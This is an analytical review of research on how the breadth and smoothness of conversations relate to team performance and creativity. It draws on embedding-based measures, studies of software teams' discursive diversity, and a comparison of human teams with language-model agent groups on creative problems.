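A detour can make the path length shorter, unlike distance on a map. Going straight from the deposit to the seaweed farm gives a path length of 1, but stopping at the compostable bottle and the packaging on the way reduces it to 0.40. This happens because cosine distance is disproportionately small for small angles.

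Semantic spread measures how much the turns vary in their distance from the centre, not their average distance. Suppose a group alternates between deposits and seaweed farms, at 0°, 90°, 0° and 90°. The centre lies halfway between the two subjects, so every turn is equally far from it and the spread is zero. If the group instead makes three remarks about deposits and one about seaweed, the spread is 0.31, even though this conversation is narrower by global coherence (0.79 compared with 0.71). A high spread therefore suggests that some turns stay near the main theme while others go far from it.

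Curvature measures how sharply the path bends on average, not how often the conversation changes direction. Hu and colleagues describe high curvature as "frequent pivots", but one bend of 150° among four straight continuations gives the same average as five bends of 30°. Step size doesn't affect curvature either, so a small change of wording can count as much as a change of subject.

High curvature can also come from returning to an earlier idea. If three consecutive turns are equally far from each other, they form an equilateral triangle, and the path bends by 120° at the middle turn. If the two steps are equally long and the bend is sharper than 120°, the third turn is closer to the first than to the second. The group that alternates between deposits and seaweed farms has only two ideas, but its curvature is 180°, the highest possible. In a real discussion, this pattern might mean that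 people keep returning to an earlier remark after someone interrupts.

### What embeddings miss

Embedding distance can show that an idea is unusual, but not that it is good. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) tested whether distance could identify creative work. A language model picked the five most distinct concepts in each text, and the researchers averaged the distances between them. Research ideas that reviewers had accepted scored 0.420, while rejected ones scored 0.435. Distance also doesn't measure relevance, so a single off-topic remark about football can set the maximum distance for a whole conversation.

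Embeddings also register disagreement poorly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) points out that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity, and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most general-purpose embeddings fail a simple test with negated sentences. If Ana says a deposit would work and Ben says it wouldn't, the exchange may look just as smooth as if he had agreed. Local coherence can show that people are talking about the same thing, but not whether they are criticising each other's ideas.

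Wording can affect the measured distance between texts. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), which applies cosine distance to conversations between two models, describes the measure as independent of the exact words. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that wording did matter for solutions to mathematics problems. They had people judge whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach, and then had a model reword solutions without changing the approach. Rewording alone could move two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches. Text that most solutions shared, such as a restatement of the problem, brought solutions closer together and hid real differences.

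A discussion protocol can create both problems. In the protocol where agents agreed with, modified or replaced the current idea, an agent that modified it had to write out the full revised idea, so consecutive turns would share a lot of text even if the change was important. An agent that agreed gave a stock reply, and several of these in a row would raise local coherence even though no agent was developing the idea.

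Lee and colleagues also found that the existing measures could usually distinguish a set of solutions that used one approach from a set that used two, but were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three. If the same is true of conversations, global coherence should distinguish a group that stays on one idea from a group that ranges widely, but may not show which of two fairly broad discussions covered more ideas.

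Human conversations also have to be transcribed, which can introduce errors. Psychiatrists use similar measures of coherence to study disorganised speech, and Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reading Between the Lines* that automatic transcription errors can make consecutive remarks look less related than they were. Hu and colleagues found that their software transcribed the meaning correctly in 93.3 per cent of the utterances they checked. Each error affects the steps before and after it, so if errors occur at random, about 13 per cent of steps involve at least one wrong utterance. Agents write their turns, so their transcripts don't have these errors.

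### How the choice of measure and model changes results

Discursive diversity averages the distances between all pairs of texts. This is the most common way to measure diversity with embeddings, but it may not be a good one. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how different the topics were. Several measures ranked the sets more accurately than the average distance did, and they advise against using the average distance.

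One reason may be that the average distance barely rises as more topics are added to a conversation that already has many. If all topics are equally common and at right angles to each other, the average is 0.90 with ten topics and 0.98 with fifty. Global coherence has the same weakness because it depends on the same average. The weakness should matter less in a short conversation, since going from two topics to four raises the average from 0.50 to 0.75.

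The results also depend on the embedding model. With one model, Su and colleagues found that average distance was weak at detecting both the number of topics and how evenly sentences were spread over them. With another it did reasonably well at both, and with a third it did well only at detecting evenness. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that three embedding models gave similar rankings of 703 pairs of language models by the distance between their responses, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. Those distances are based on almost 190,000 responses, so they are probably more stable than the score of a single conversation.

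Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis with a larger embedding model. Lower global coherence was still associated with more creative ideas. The standardised coefficient shrank from −0.40 to −0.21 among agent groups but changed little among human groups, from −0.46 to −0.50. The direction of the relationship therefore seems more reliable than its size. Both embedding models are from the Qwen3 series, so a model from another developer would have been a stronger test.

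Comparing human text directly with AI text is even riskier. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), people's ideas were more diverse than a language model's by every measure, but the standardised gap was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large when measured with embeddings as when measured with categories of ideas. Part of this difference may come from style, because a language model tends to phrase its ideas in similar ways. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) does not use embedding distance to compare texts from different models, because differences between the models usually dominate the result. Hu and colleagues partly avoided the problem by standardising human and agent conversations separately and asking which conversations within each group led to more creative ideas.

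They also say that their nine measures are specific to their study and that nobody had previously validated them as measures of how creativity works. One way to validate such a measure is to compare it with independent judgements of the same texts. For *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), two language models rated the similarity of 200 pairs of conversation excerpts without seeing the embedding distances, and the researchers checked how well the ratings matched the distances. Human raters would be a more independent check, because language models may make some of the same errors as the embedding model.

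## Evidence from working software teams

A brainstorming session has one purpose and usually ends within an hour, but a software project lasts for months and requires the same people to agree on a plan, solve problems as they come up, and fit their work together. Lix and colleagues studied whether teams do better when their members express different meanings during some of these tasks and similar meanings during others. They measured discursive diversity, the average distance in meaning between what different team members write.

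### The teams and their deadlines

The teams worked through Gigster, an online platform that assembles freelance developers into temporary teams for paying clients. The study covers 117 teams and 421 people between early 2015 and late 2017. A typical team had five members from three or four countries, including a project manager, a designer and one or more engineers. They had no shared office and communicated almost entirely through Slack. The researchers had more than 800,000 Slack messages. However, they report an average of 1,873 messages per team in public channels, which comes to only about 219,000 across the 117 teams. The scores may therefore be based on much less text than the full set of messages.

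Projects lasted 159 days on average and consisted of milestones about two weeks long. At the end of each milestone, the client accepted or rejected the team's work. Lix and colleagues counted a milestone as a success if the team delivered it on time. The platform recorded a milestone as delayed if the client found the work poor or incomplete, so this outcome reflects quality as well as speed. It doesn't measure originality, because a team that delivered a dull but acceptable design on time still succeeded.

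### Why thirds of a milestone are a proxy

All the teams used Scrum, a common way of organising software projects. At the start of a milestone, the team agrees on its goals and who will do what. In the middle, members solve technical problems and criticise each other's designs. At the end, they put the parts together and review the result. Lix and colleagues classed the first and last stages as mainly coordination and the middle stage as mainly problem-solving.

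They had no record of what each team was doing on a given day, so they divided every milestone into three equal periods and assumed that these matched the three stages. If a team finished planning after two days of a 15-day milestone, the next three days of problem-solving would count as planning.

The assumption has some support. Managers and team leaders said the stages took about the same amount of time, and words such as "timeline", "budget" and "handoff" were more common in the first and last thirds than in the middle. That difference is an average, so individual milestones could still have followed another schedule. Dividing milestones into quarters or fifths gave the same basic pattern, although *Timing Differences*, an earlier draft of the study, adds that the results were weaker for some of the periods in between.

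The draft also quotes one team's chat from a milestone that the team delivered on time. The last column shows how many standard deviations the team's discursive diversity was above or below average.

| Stage | What the team discussed | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A late request from the client, and the delivery date | −1.00 |
| Problem-solving | Whether users need to see and export past records | +0.89 |
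| Integration | A fault that appears when two devices are in different time zones | −1.26 |

In the middle stage, the project manager wanted a page of past records, and an engineer objected that the app was never meant for analysing them. They settled on a smaller addition to an existing page. By the last stage, the engineer had a solution to the time-zone fault, and the manager simply agreed to it.

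### Diversity helped at one stage and hurt at two

A team's discursive diversity at each stage of a milestone predicted whether it delivered on time, but its average diversity over the whole milestone did not. Lix and colleagues used a statistical model to compare high diversity (one standard deviation above the mean) with low diversity (one standard deviation below). In the coordination stages, the predicted chance of success was 0.37 with high diversity and 0.46 with low diversity. The pattern reversed in the problem-solving stage, with 0.47 for high diversity and 0.37 for low.

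An average can hide this pattern. Suppose one team scores 0.55 in planning, 0.76 in problem-solving and 0.55 in integration, while another scores 0.69, 0.48 and 0.69. Both average 0.62, but the first team has the pattern that was associated with success and the second has the opposite.

Research on team diversity in general also finds little effect on average. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of more than 600 reports. Diverse teams did slightly better, but diversity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in performance, according to The People Space's *Team diversity and performance*. The average effect could be small because benefits at some stages offset costs at others, or because diversity makes little difference at any stage. Much of that research also concerns who is on a team rather than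 how differently its members talk. Among the software teams, discursive diversity was at most weakly correlated with the mix of genders, countries and job roles.

Teams in the data for *Timing Differences* delivered about 66 per cent of milestones on time, so the predicted chances of 37 to 47 per cent are not actual success rates. The differences between high and low diversity are more informative than the predicted chances themselves, and they were similar in the draft, which used another kind of model. In the draft, going from low to high diversity in the planning stage reduced the chance of success from 70 per cent to just over 60.

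The evidence for each stage is fairly thin. The draft's models by stage used 487 milestones, about four per team. The estimates for the three stages were only 2.0 to 2.4 times their standard errors, and researchers usually require about 2, but all three were in the direction that Lix and colleagues expected.

The draft concludes that successful teams can adjust their diversity to the task. But its models add up a separate estimate for each stage, so a team with a focused planning stage gets the same predicted benefit whether or not it becomes more diverse afterwards. The results therefore support having the right level of diversity at each stage, but they don't show whether changing the level brings any further benefit.

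Discursive diversity also combines what people talk about with how they talk about it, and these can move in opposite directions. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017) found that more politically polarised groups of Wikipedia editors discussed fewer topics but used more varied wording. *Timing Differences* tried to separate the two by sorting the teams' messages into 12 topics, such as design, payments and testing. How much members differed in their topics was unrelated to success, and the pattern by stage remained after taking these differences into account. However, the topic score was calculated only once per milestone, so it can't show whether differences in topic mattered at a particular stage. Neither the topic score nor the discursive diversity score can detect smoothness.

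### Members who shift together

Two teams can have the same average shift even when it is spread differently among their members. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each move a distance of 0.3 in meaning between planning and problem-solving. In another team, one person moves 0.9 and the other two don't move at all. The average shift is 0.3 in both teams, but the variance is zero in the first and 0.18 in the second.

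Lix and colleagues measured how far each person's language moved from one stage to the next across the three stages, and how much this distance varied within the team. Teams whose members shifted by similar amounts (one standard deviation below the mean in variation) had a predicted chance of success of 0.53, compared with 0.40 for teams whose members shifted unevenly (one standard deviation above). These estimates control for team diversity at each stage. The average size of the shift did not predict success by itself.

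The researchers' explanation is that people work better when they change pace together. But the measure records only how far each person moves, not in which direction. If Ana turned to payments and Ben to page design, they would count as shifting together as long as they moved equally far. Uneven shifts may also partly reflect uneven participation. The average meaning of a few short messages can vary a lot by chance, so someone who writes little can appear to have moved a long way.

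The researchers also analyzed separately how far the other members were from the leader and how far they were from each other. Only distance from the leader seemed to matter for performance, and in the problem-solving stage even that result disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much the other members differed from each other. They suggest that good leaders keep everyone close to the leader's view during coordination and let people depart from it during problem-solving. They had not planned this analysis as a test of the theory, so their suggestion is best treated as an idea for further research.

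### What comparing a team with itself rules out

Lix and colleagues used team fixed effects, which means they compared each team's milestones only with other milestones of the same team. Strong teams might both talk differently and deliver on time for unrelated reasons, but a team's overall skill can't distort this comparison because it is the same for the milestones the team meets and the ones it misses. The same goes for anything else that stays constant during a project, such as its overall difficulty, a demanding client or the leader's past experience. They also accounted for how long each milestone was and whether it came early or late in the project.

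Fixed effects do not remove anything that changes from one milestone to the next. Suppose a payment page stops working three days before a deadline. One team member suspects the server, another the card company and a third the new form. Their discursive diversity rises, and they finish the milestone late. The data would show high diversity in the last stage followed by failure, even though the broken page caused both.

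Lix and colleagues give a different example of how trouble could change the way people talk. A team that is confident of success may feel free to express varied ideas, while one that expects to miss its deadline may narrow its ambitions. This reverse causation could explain why diversity went with success in the problem-solving stage. It can't explain why diversity went with failure in the last stage, but a fault like the one on the payment page could, by causing both. Together, the two explanations could account for much of the pattern. The planning stage is less open to these objections because there has been less time for things to go wrong, though a team may know from the start that a milestone will be hard.

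The researchers say that a convincing test would involve encouraging randomly chosen teams to be more or less diverse at particular stages and then comparing their results. Including teams that meet in person would also help, since tone of voice and facial expressions may make up for differences in wording.

### Other evidence on timing

*Expressly Different* (Lix, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019), an earlier analysis of the same 117 teams, reported that discursive diversity generally went with better performance. Diversity helped when the next milestone was far off and hurt as the milestone approached. The 2022 paper found no overall benefit, and found that diversity hurt in the first third of a milestone, when the deadline is furthest away. The two analyses agree about the period just before a deadline, so the case for narrowing down at the end is stronger than the case for staying focused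 at the start.

*Mood at the Midpoint*, which repeatedly surveyed teams preparing for a military competition, also supports narrowing down at the end. The results largely supported the prediction that teams do best if they explore a lot early on and less in the second half. Unlike the software teams, these teams benefited from exploring at the start. One possible reason is that the software teams had already agreed with their clients on what to deliver, so their first task was to divide up the work.

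The same study suggests why some teams keep exploring for too long. Its theory is that people take a good mood at the midpoint as a sign that their approach is working, so they stop looking for others, while a bad mood keeps them searching as the deadline approaches. If that also happens in software teams, late diversity may be partly a symptom of a project that is already going badly.

*Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (2025) found that the language used in design reviews became less similar over time when the idea under discussion was successful, and more similar when it was unsuccessful. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for software teams, because people in a design review are still developing an idea and don't yet have to assemble a product. The finding isn't fully independent evidence, since the researchers were checking whether a new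 method would reproduce an earlier study's results.

They propose that software could follow such trends during a conversation and forecast whether a design will succeed. Amir Goldberg, who worked on the software-team study, is more cautious in *Think Different — Sometimes. Teams Succeed When They Balance Creativity and Focus* (Waikar, 2022). He thinks such tools are more useful to people who want to understand their own work than to managers who want to supervise it. Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis by stage on new software teams, so a manager who acted on a live diversity score would be relying on evidence from one set of projects.

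Timing can also mean when people communicate. According to Northeastern University, Christoph Riedl and Anita Woolley divided 260 software developers into 52 teams of five and gave every team ten days to write a program for choosing what to pack in a space shuttle's medical kit. Teams that communicated in bursts produced better programs. So did teams whose members exchanged more varied information, according to the Network Science Institute's *New paper by NETSI professor Chris Riedl* (2016). Every team had the same task, so easier assignments can't explain these differences. But the teams chose their own rhythm, so communicating in bursts may have been a result of good teamwork as much as a cause. The result fits the experiment in which groups found the shortest route more often when they compared solutions only at intervals.

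### Differences between people and breadth within them

A group can hold many ideas without its members disagreeing. Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava (2020), in *Duality in Diversity*, illustrate this with two organisations and two beliefs about how to work. In one organisation, half the employees hold only the first belief and half hold only the second. In the other, every employee holds both. Employees differ from one another only in the first organisation, so discursive diversity would register the variety there but not in the second.

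Corritore and colleagues looked for both kinds of variety in 512,246 reviews that employees of 492 large American companies wrote on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. They used a program to sort the text into 500 topics, then measured differences between people by how much the topics varied among reviewers of the same company, and breadth within people by how widely each review was spread over topics.

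Companies with larger differences between people were less profitable. An increase of one standard deviation in these differences was associated with a return on assets about 0.35 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 1.45 per cent. Companies with more breadth within people had more patents and a higher stock market value relative to their assets, which the researchers treat as signs of innovation. These relationships were also modest, at 0.07 standard deviations for the number of patents and 0.15 for market value. Differences between people were not related to patents or market value, and breadth within people was not related to profitability, so in principle a company could have the benefits of breadth without making coordination harder.

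This is weaker evidence about cause and effect than the study of software teams. Companies' reviews changed too little over the period for the researchers to compare each company with itself, so they compared it with others of similar size in the same industry. Another factor, such as good management, could therefore affect both a company's reviews and its results. The reviews also come from people who chose to write them, and they describe a company's culture rather than record how its employees solve problems.

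The data from software teams only partly test the idea. Members whose language varied more from stage to stage tended to be in teams with higher discursive diversity, but those teams were no more likely to deliver on time. On-time delivery is closer to efficient execution than to innovation, so the study could have missed a benefit for original work.

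## Human groups and agent groups on the same creative tasks

The software teams built what their clients had asked for, so their results provide little evidence about how groups come up with original ideas. To study originality directly, Hu and colleagues gave human teams and agent groups the same creative problems. Judges rated the ideas without knowing who had produced them, and the researchers measured the breadth and smoothness of the conversations.

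### The problems and the groups

Two of the six problems were about society (plastic waste and educational inequality) and two were about business (unreliable supply chains and employees who quit). The other two were invented. In one, a pandemic spreads when people say the word "sorry". In the other, researchers discover that singing in the shower for at least 20 minutes is good for health. A model's training text is unlikely to include solutions to these two problems, so they help show whether agents are only repeating ideas from that text.

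The researchers recruited 462 people, about half of them students, who formed 74 teams of three and 40 teams of six. Each team worked on three of the problems, with up to 12 minutes to discuss each one and submit a single idea. The 114 teams produced 341 usable ideas.

The agent groups also had three or six members. Some were made up of copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers directly. Others were made up of copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem in a long internal text before answering. The researchers set o3 to either low or high reasoning effort. A fourth kind of group mixed o3 with DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 under all 71 combinations of settings, but tested the other groups only under those with three agents and varied personas. The groups produced 4,541 usable ideas, and single agents produced another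 179.

People and language models write differently, and a judge who recognised the style might rate the source instead of the idea, so GPT-4.1 reworded every idea in plain language, in under 100 words and without brand names or jargon. Five trained judges then rated the human and agent ideas for each problem, mixed together in random order. Their combined ratings were fairly reliable, at 0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness on a scale where 1 is perfect.

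The rewording may not have fully hidden whether an idea came from a human or an agent. GPT-4.1 had instructions to keep short ideas at about their original length, so a brief human idea could still have stood out beside a detailed agent one. GPT-4.1 also reworded many ideas that it had produced, and it may have conveyed those more faithfully than the human ones. The blinding would be more convincing if the judges had tried to guess each idea's source and failed.

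### How large the gap was

The agent groups' ideas scored 0.297 for creativity on average, compared with 0.151 for the human teams', a difference of 1.5 standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen agent idea would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 86 per cent of the time. Agents had the higher average on every problem, as the table of average scores shows, though its agent column also includes ideas from single agents.

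| Problem | Human teams | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Educational inequality | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Plastic waste | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Supply chains | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Employees who quit | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| "Sorry" pandemic | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Singing in the shower | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The agents' lead was 0.12 on the two invented problems, somewhat smaller than on most of the others. Memorised solutions might therefore explain part of the lead, but probably not most of it.

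Nearly all of the agent groups' lead came from novelty, where they averaged 0.53 and the human teams averaged 0.31. Usefulness was about equal, at 0.58 for the agent groups and 0.57 for the human teams. The judges rated novelty relative to the other ideas in the study, so an idea that already existed elsewhere could still score well. They judged usefulness from a short description, and nobody tried to carry out the ideas.

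The average scores in Hu and colleagues' study suggest that people and agents both faced a trade-off between novelty and usefulness, although the paper reports that agents largely overcame it. If novelty and usefulness were unrelated, the average creativity score would equal average novelty times average usefulness, which is 0.176 for people and 0.310 for agent groups. Both actual averages are lower, so the more novel ideas tended to be less useful in both cases. The implied correlation is roughly −0.6 for people and −0.5 for agents. The agents did better mainly because their ideas were more novel on average, not because the trade-off was much weaker for them.

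The agents' lead extended to the best ideas. The top 5 per cent of agent ideas scored above 0.47, while the top 5 per cent of human ideas scored above 0.31. Agents also produced all ten of the most creative ideas for every problem, but about 93 per cent of all the ideas came from agents, so chance alone would have given them about 56 of the 60 places. Human teams took 12 of the top 60 places on novelty alone and 15 on usefulness alone, compared with the four or so that their share of the ideas would predict. None of those human ideas was both novel and useful enough to reach the top ten for creativity.

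### How much of the gap comes from working in a group

Single agents did much better than the human teams. Working alone, a GPT-4.1 agent averaged 0.253, and an o3 agent averaged 0.289 at low effort and 0.306 at high effort. The best group arrangement for each model added only 0.04 to 0.06. Part of that gain may be luck, because the comparison used whichever arrangement scored highest. Most of the gap between human teams and agent groups would therefore remain if the agents worked alone.

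The study has no matching scores for people working alone. The human teams talked aloud, which halved the number of ideas in Diehl and Stroebe's brainstorming experiments. People who wrote down ideas separately and then met might have done better. However, each team had to submit a single idea, and in Girotra and colleagues' experiment, even groups whose members started alone chose ideas only about as good as their average one.

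### Five discussion protocols

The comparison between people and agents cannot show what makes a conversation productive, since people and language models differ in so many ways. Comparisons among the agent groups are more informative because the researchers decided how each group would work. They used five protocols:

- **No discussion.** The agents proposed ideas and rated them all from 1 to 10, and the idea with the highest average became the group's answer.
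- **Open discussion.** The agents talked freely for 30 or 60 turns. One of them, picked at random, then condensed the whole discussion into a single idea.
- **Instructed discussion.** On each turn, an agent agreed with the current idea, modified it substantially or replaced it.
- **Iterative refinement.** On each turn, one agent proposed a new idea. All the agents rated it alongside the current idea and some recent ones, and the highest-rated became the current idea. The discussion ended when the same idea had won several rounds in a row or the turns ran out.
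- **Progressive improvement.** After a first round of ideas, each agent wrote five radically different ones. The agents picked the most novel of these and then refined them to be more useful.

The table gives the average creativity scores for settings that all four kinds of group shared.

| Protocol | GPT-4.1 | o3, low effort | o3, high effort | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 0.212 | 0.331 | 0.322 | 0.313 |
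| Open discussion | 0.224 | 0.307 | 0.329 | 0.283 |
| Instructed discussion | 0.277 | 0.341 | 0.345 | 0.295 |
| Progressive improvement | 0.296 | 0.332 | 0.324 | 0.308 |
| Iterative refinement | 0.308 | 0.345 | 0.343 | 0.309 |

For GPT-4.1, iterative refinement raised creativity by 45 per cent compared with no discussion. Novelty almost doubled, from 0.31 to 0.61, while usefulness fell from 0.67 to 0.53. Exploration carries little risk under this protocol. Every turn has to bring a new idea, but a bad one wastes only that turn, because the agents can keep the idea they already have. The simulated agents that adopt only better solutions are protected in the same way, but they use the true scores, while the GPT-4.1 agents relied on their own ratings.

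Open discussion barely helped GPT-4.1. Groups scored lower than a single GPT-4.1 agent both with open discussion and with no discussion. This may be chance, since there were only 30 single-agent ideas per model, but several copies of a model do not always do better than one. Average novelty after open discussion was only 0.34. The final step may be part of the reason, since an agent that has to condense 30 turns into one idea may leave out whatever was unusual.

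Some protocols also use far more computation than others, and a model that produces more text has more chances to find a good idea. Hu and colleagues checked for this and found that the amount of text made almost no difference. However, they checked only groups that held a discussion. The result supports the ranking of the protocols, but extra computation may still have contributed to GPT-4.1's gain over no discussion.

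The protocol hardly affected the creativity scores of o3 groups at high effort, which ranged only from 0.322 to 0.345, but it did change the kind of ideas they had. Progressive improvement produced more novel but less useful ideas (0.67 for novelty and 0.49 for usefulness) than open discussion (0.47 and 0.71). These differences nearly cancelled out because the researchers multiplied the two ratings to score creativity. Someone who mainly wants a novel idea, or a practical one, would therefore still have reason to choose between protocols for o3.

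The researchers suggest that a reasoning model already does internally what a good protocol makes GPT-4.1 do. Consistent with this, creativity varied across protocols by 0.096 for GPT-4.1, 0.038 for o3 at low effort and 0.023 for o3 at high effort. But GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so the difference between them may have other causes, and the difference between the two o3 settings is small enough to be chance.

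*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) provides some independent support. In the study, 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Reasoning models covered a wider range of ideas than models without reasoning, which kept producing similar ones. If this holds generally, a protocol that forces a group to explore should help most with models that would otherwise stay close to one idea.

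Discussion did not help the groups of mixed models, and open discussion made their ideas significantly less creative. The mixed groups may have scored lower than the o3 groups because DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini were weaker at these problems, not because the models were mixed. We can't tell which, because the results do not include groups made up only of DeepSeek-R1 or only of Gemini.

### Personas, group size and speaking order

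Designers often give agents different personas in the hope of more varied ideas. Hu and colleagues based personas on their human participants and tested them with GPT-4.1. Groups with varied personas scored 0.267 for creativity, groups with one shared persona 0.258, and groups without personas 0.269. These differences could be due to chance. But both kinds of persona made ideas less novel and more useful. Novelty was 0.54 without personas and 0.48 with varied ones. An agent playing an ordinary person may propose the kind of idea an ordinary person would have. C2D3, the Cambridge research centre that helped to fund the work, reports in *AI teams significantly outperform human teams at creative problem-solving* that the team plans to study personas further.

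Larger groups were not significantly more or less creative, but size affected people and agents differently. The ideas from GPT-4.1 groups of six were more novel and less useful than those from groups of three. The ideas from human teams of six were more useful than those from teams of three, and perhaps less novel. A larger group therefore seems to have moved GPT-4.1 towards exploration and people towards safer ideas, although the evidence for the human teams is weak.

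Allowing agents 60 turns instead of 30 made no difference, and neither did using a fixed speaking order instead of a random one. Having each agent rate how much it wanted to speak, and letting the one with the highest rating go next, lowered creativity by about 0.015 compared with a random order. The researchers suspect that this favoured confident agents, much as a few people can dominate a meeting.

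Among agent groups that didn't discuss their ideas, those whose members worked independently scored 0.033 lower than those whose members could see each other's ideas. Decades of brainstorming research found the opposite in people, who usually do better apart, mainly because they don't have to wait for a turn. Agents lose nothing by waiting, and copies of one model are likely to repeat each other when they work apart. However, the agents that saw earlier ideas were also told to propose something different, and that instruction may have helped more than seeing the ideas did. A fair test would tell independent agents which ideas were already taken without showing them how anyone had developed them.

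### Which conversations led to creative ideas

The researchers then analysed 308 human discussions and 3,574 agent conversations, using the nine measures of a conversation's path to look for features associated with creative ideas. They had preregistered a plan for exploratory text analysis, but the path analysis went beyond it, so its results are better treated as leads than as confirmed predictions.

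In both human and agent groups, broader conversations were associated with more creative ideas. The coefficient for global coherence, which is lower in broader conversations, was −0.463 for human teams and −0.400 for agent groups. If two human discussions matched on the other eight measures but one had a global coherence one standard deviation lower, the idea from that discussion would score on average 0.46 standard deviations higher, or about 0.04 points. This is modest compared with the gap of 0.146 between people and agents.

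The other results differed between human teams and agent groups. Among human teams, creative ideas were also associated with smoothness (+0.233) and with curvature, or sharp bends in the path (+0.207). Among agent groups, they were associated with high semantic spread (+0.227), short paths (−0.122) and a small maximum distance between turns (−0.276), but had no clear association with smoothness. Hu and colleagues conclude that people do well when they explore widely in connected steps, while agents can jump directly from one idea to another.

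Among human teams whose discussions were equally broad, those with smoother discussions tended to do better. This matches the account of brainstorming as a search through memory, in which a related remark helps a person keep thinking along the same line. Smooth conversations tend to be narrower, however, so the result doesn't mean that they led to better ideas overall. A team that stayed on one subject to make its conversation smoother would lose breadth, which had the stronger link to creativity.

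The coefficient for path length may be the same for human and agent groups, because the estimate for human teams (−0.027) is too uncertain to establish a difference. For smoothness, curvature, spread and maximum distance, the difference between the human and agent coefficients was at least three times its standard error. These tests somewhat overstate the certainty of the differences, because most human teams contributed three discussions each and the main analysis treated those discussions as unrelated.

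### Comparing agent groups with the same model and protocol

All the human teams worked in the same way, but the agent groups used different models and protocols, which can create a misleading pattern. If o3 groups range more widely than GPT-4.1 groups and also have better ideas, breadth will appear to help even if it makes no difference within either kind of group. The researchers' fuller statistical models adjust for these differences. Every column in the table adjusts for the problem being solved, and brackets mark coefficients that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

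| Measure | Human teams | Agent groups | Agent groups, adjusted for model | Agent groups, adjusted for model and protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global coherence | −0.46 | −0.40 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Local coherence (smoothness) | +0.23 | (−0.05) | +0.10 | (+0.02) |
| Curvature | +0.21 | (−0.04) | (−0.02) | (0.00) |
| Semantic spread | (+0.04) | +0.23 | +0.08 | (+0.03) |
| Path length | (−0.03) | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
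| Maximum distance | (−0.03) | −0.28 | −0.08 | (−0.05) |

When the comparison controls for both model and protocol, the coefficient for breadth shrinks from −0.400 to −0.120, and semantic spread and maximum distance are no longer significant. Most of the change comes from controlling for the model alone, which suggests that much of the original pattern reflected which model a group used rather than how it conducted its discussion.

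Path length remains significant, but shorter discussions probably don't cause better ideas. Two of the three protocols in this analysis could end early, so groups that found a good idea quickly may have stopped. When the researchers varied the number of turns, creativity did not change.

Adjusting for protocol can also remove too much. If iterative refinement helps by making conversations broader, comparing only groups with the same protocol leaves out that part of breadth's effect, so the true effect could be larger than −0.120. The adjusted figure is still the better one to compare with the human result, because all the human teams followed the same procedure. On that comparison, breadth mattered considerably more for people than for agents.

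The human figures have a similar weakness, because a team of quick, well-read people might both range widely and have good ideas. Comparing each discussion only with others by the same team, as Lix and colleagues did with software milestones, would have ruled this out.

The evidence that agents don't benefit from smoother conversations is also weaker than the headline result suggests, and weaker than the evidence that smoothness and creativity went together in human teams. When the comparison controls for the model but not the protocol, smoother agent conversations went with slightly more creative ideas (+0.10). The relationship disappears when it also controls for the protocol.

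### How much the path explains

The path measures alone explained 8.6 per cent of the variation in creativity among agent groups and 11.6 per cent among human teams. Hu and colleagues write in several places that these measures account for 32.6 per cent of the variation among agent groups, but that figure comes from a statistical model that also includes the problem, the AI model and the protocol. For o3 at high effort, the path measures alone explained 10.3 per cent, while the reported 46.4 per cent includes differences between problems.

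The path measures may add even less to what a designer already knows, which is the problem, the AI model and the protocol. In a separate analysis of 3,223 agent ideas, those three factors alone explained 22.7 per cent of the variation. The analysis that added the path measures explained about 24 per cent. The two analyses cover different sets of ideas, so the difference isn't an exact measure of what the path measures contribute, but their contribution is unlikely to be large.

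The experiment shows that designers can change a conversation's path. The protocol accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in maximum distance, and the choice of model for about 31 per cent of the variation in smoothness. Hu and colleagues propose that designers run a few trial conversations, measure their paths, and then choose a protocol that corrects any weakness. For example, if a group stays too narrow, the designer could choose a protocol that forces it to consider new ideas.

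This would work only if changing the path also changed the quality of the ideas, which the experiment did not test separately. The results for o3 cast some doubt on this because the protocol changed how far its conversations ranged but barely affected its creativity scores. A direct test would keep the model and protocol the same, instruct only some groups to range more widely, and compare the ratings.

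### Two conversations about plastic waste

The two conversations that illustrate the path analysis show how much the measures can miss. Both come from GPT-4.1 groups in an instructed discussion. The paper's table of excerpts swaps their headings, but its text and figure make clear which conversation is which.

The wide-ranging conversation, whose final idea scored 0.551, began with a scheme in which people exchange plastic for digital credits. The next agent turned the credits into blockchain tokens. Others then proposed packaging with chips that store its history, and DNA tags that record what each item is made of. One agent was satisfied with the tags, but the next proposed neighbourhood factories that turn plastic into building materials. The final idea was a set of floating gardens where plants and microbes would consume plastic in city waterways.

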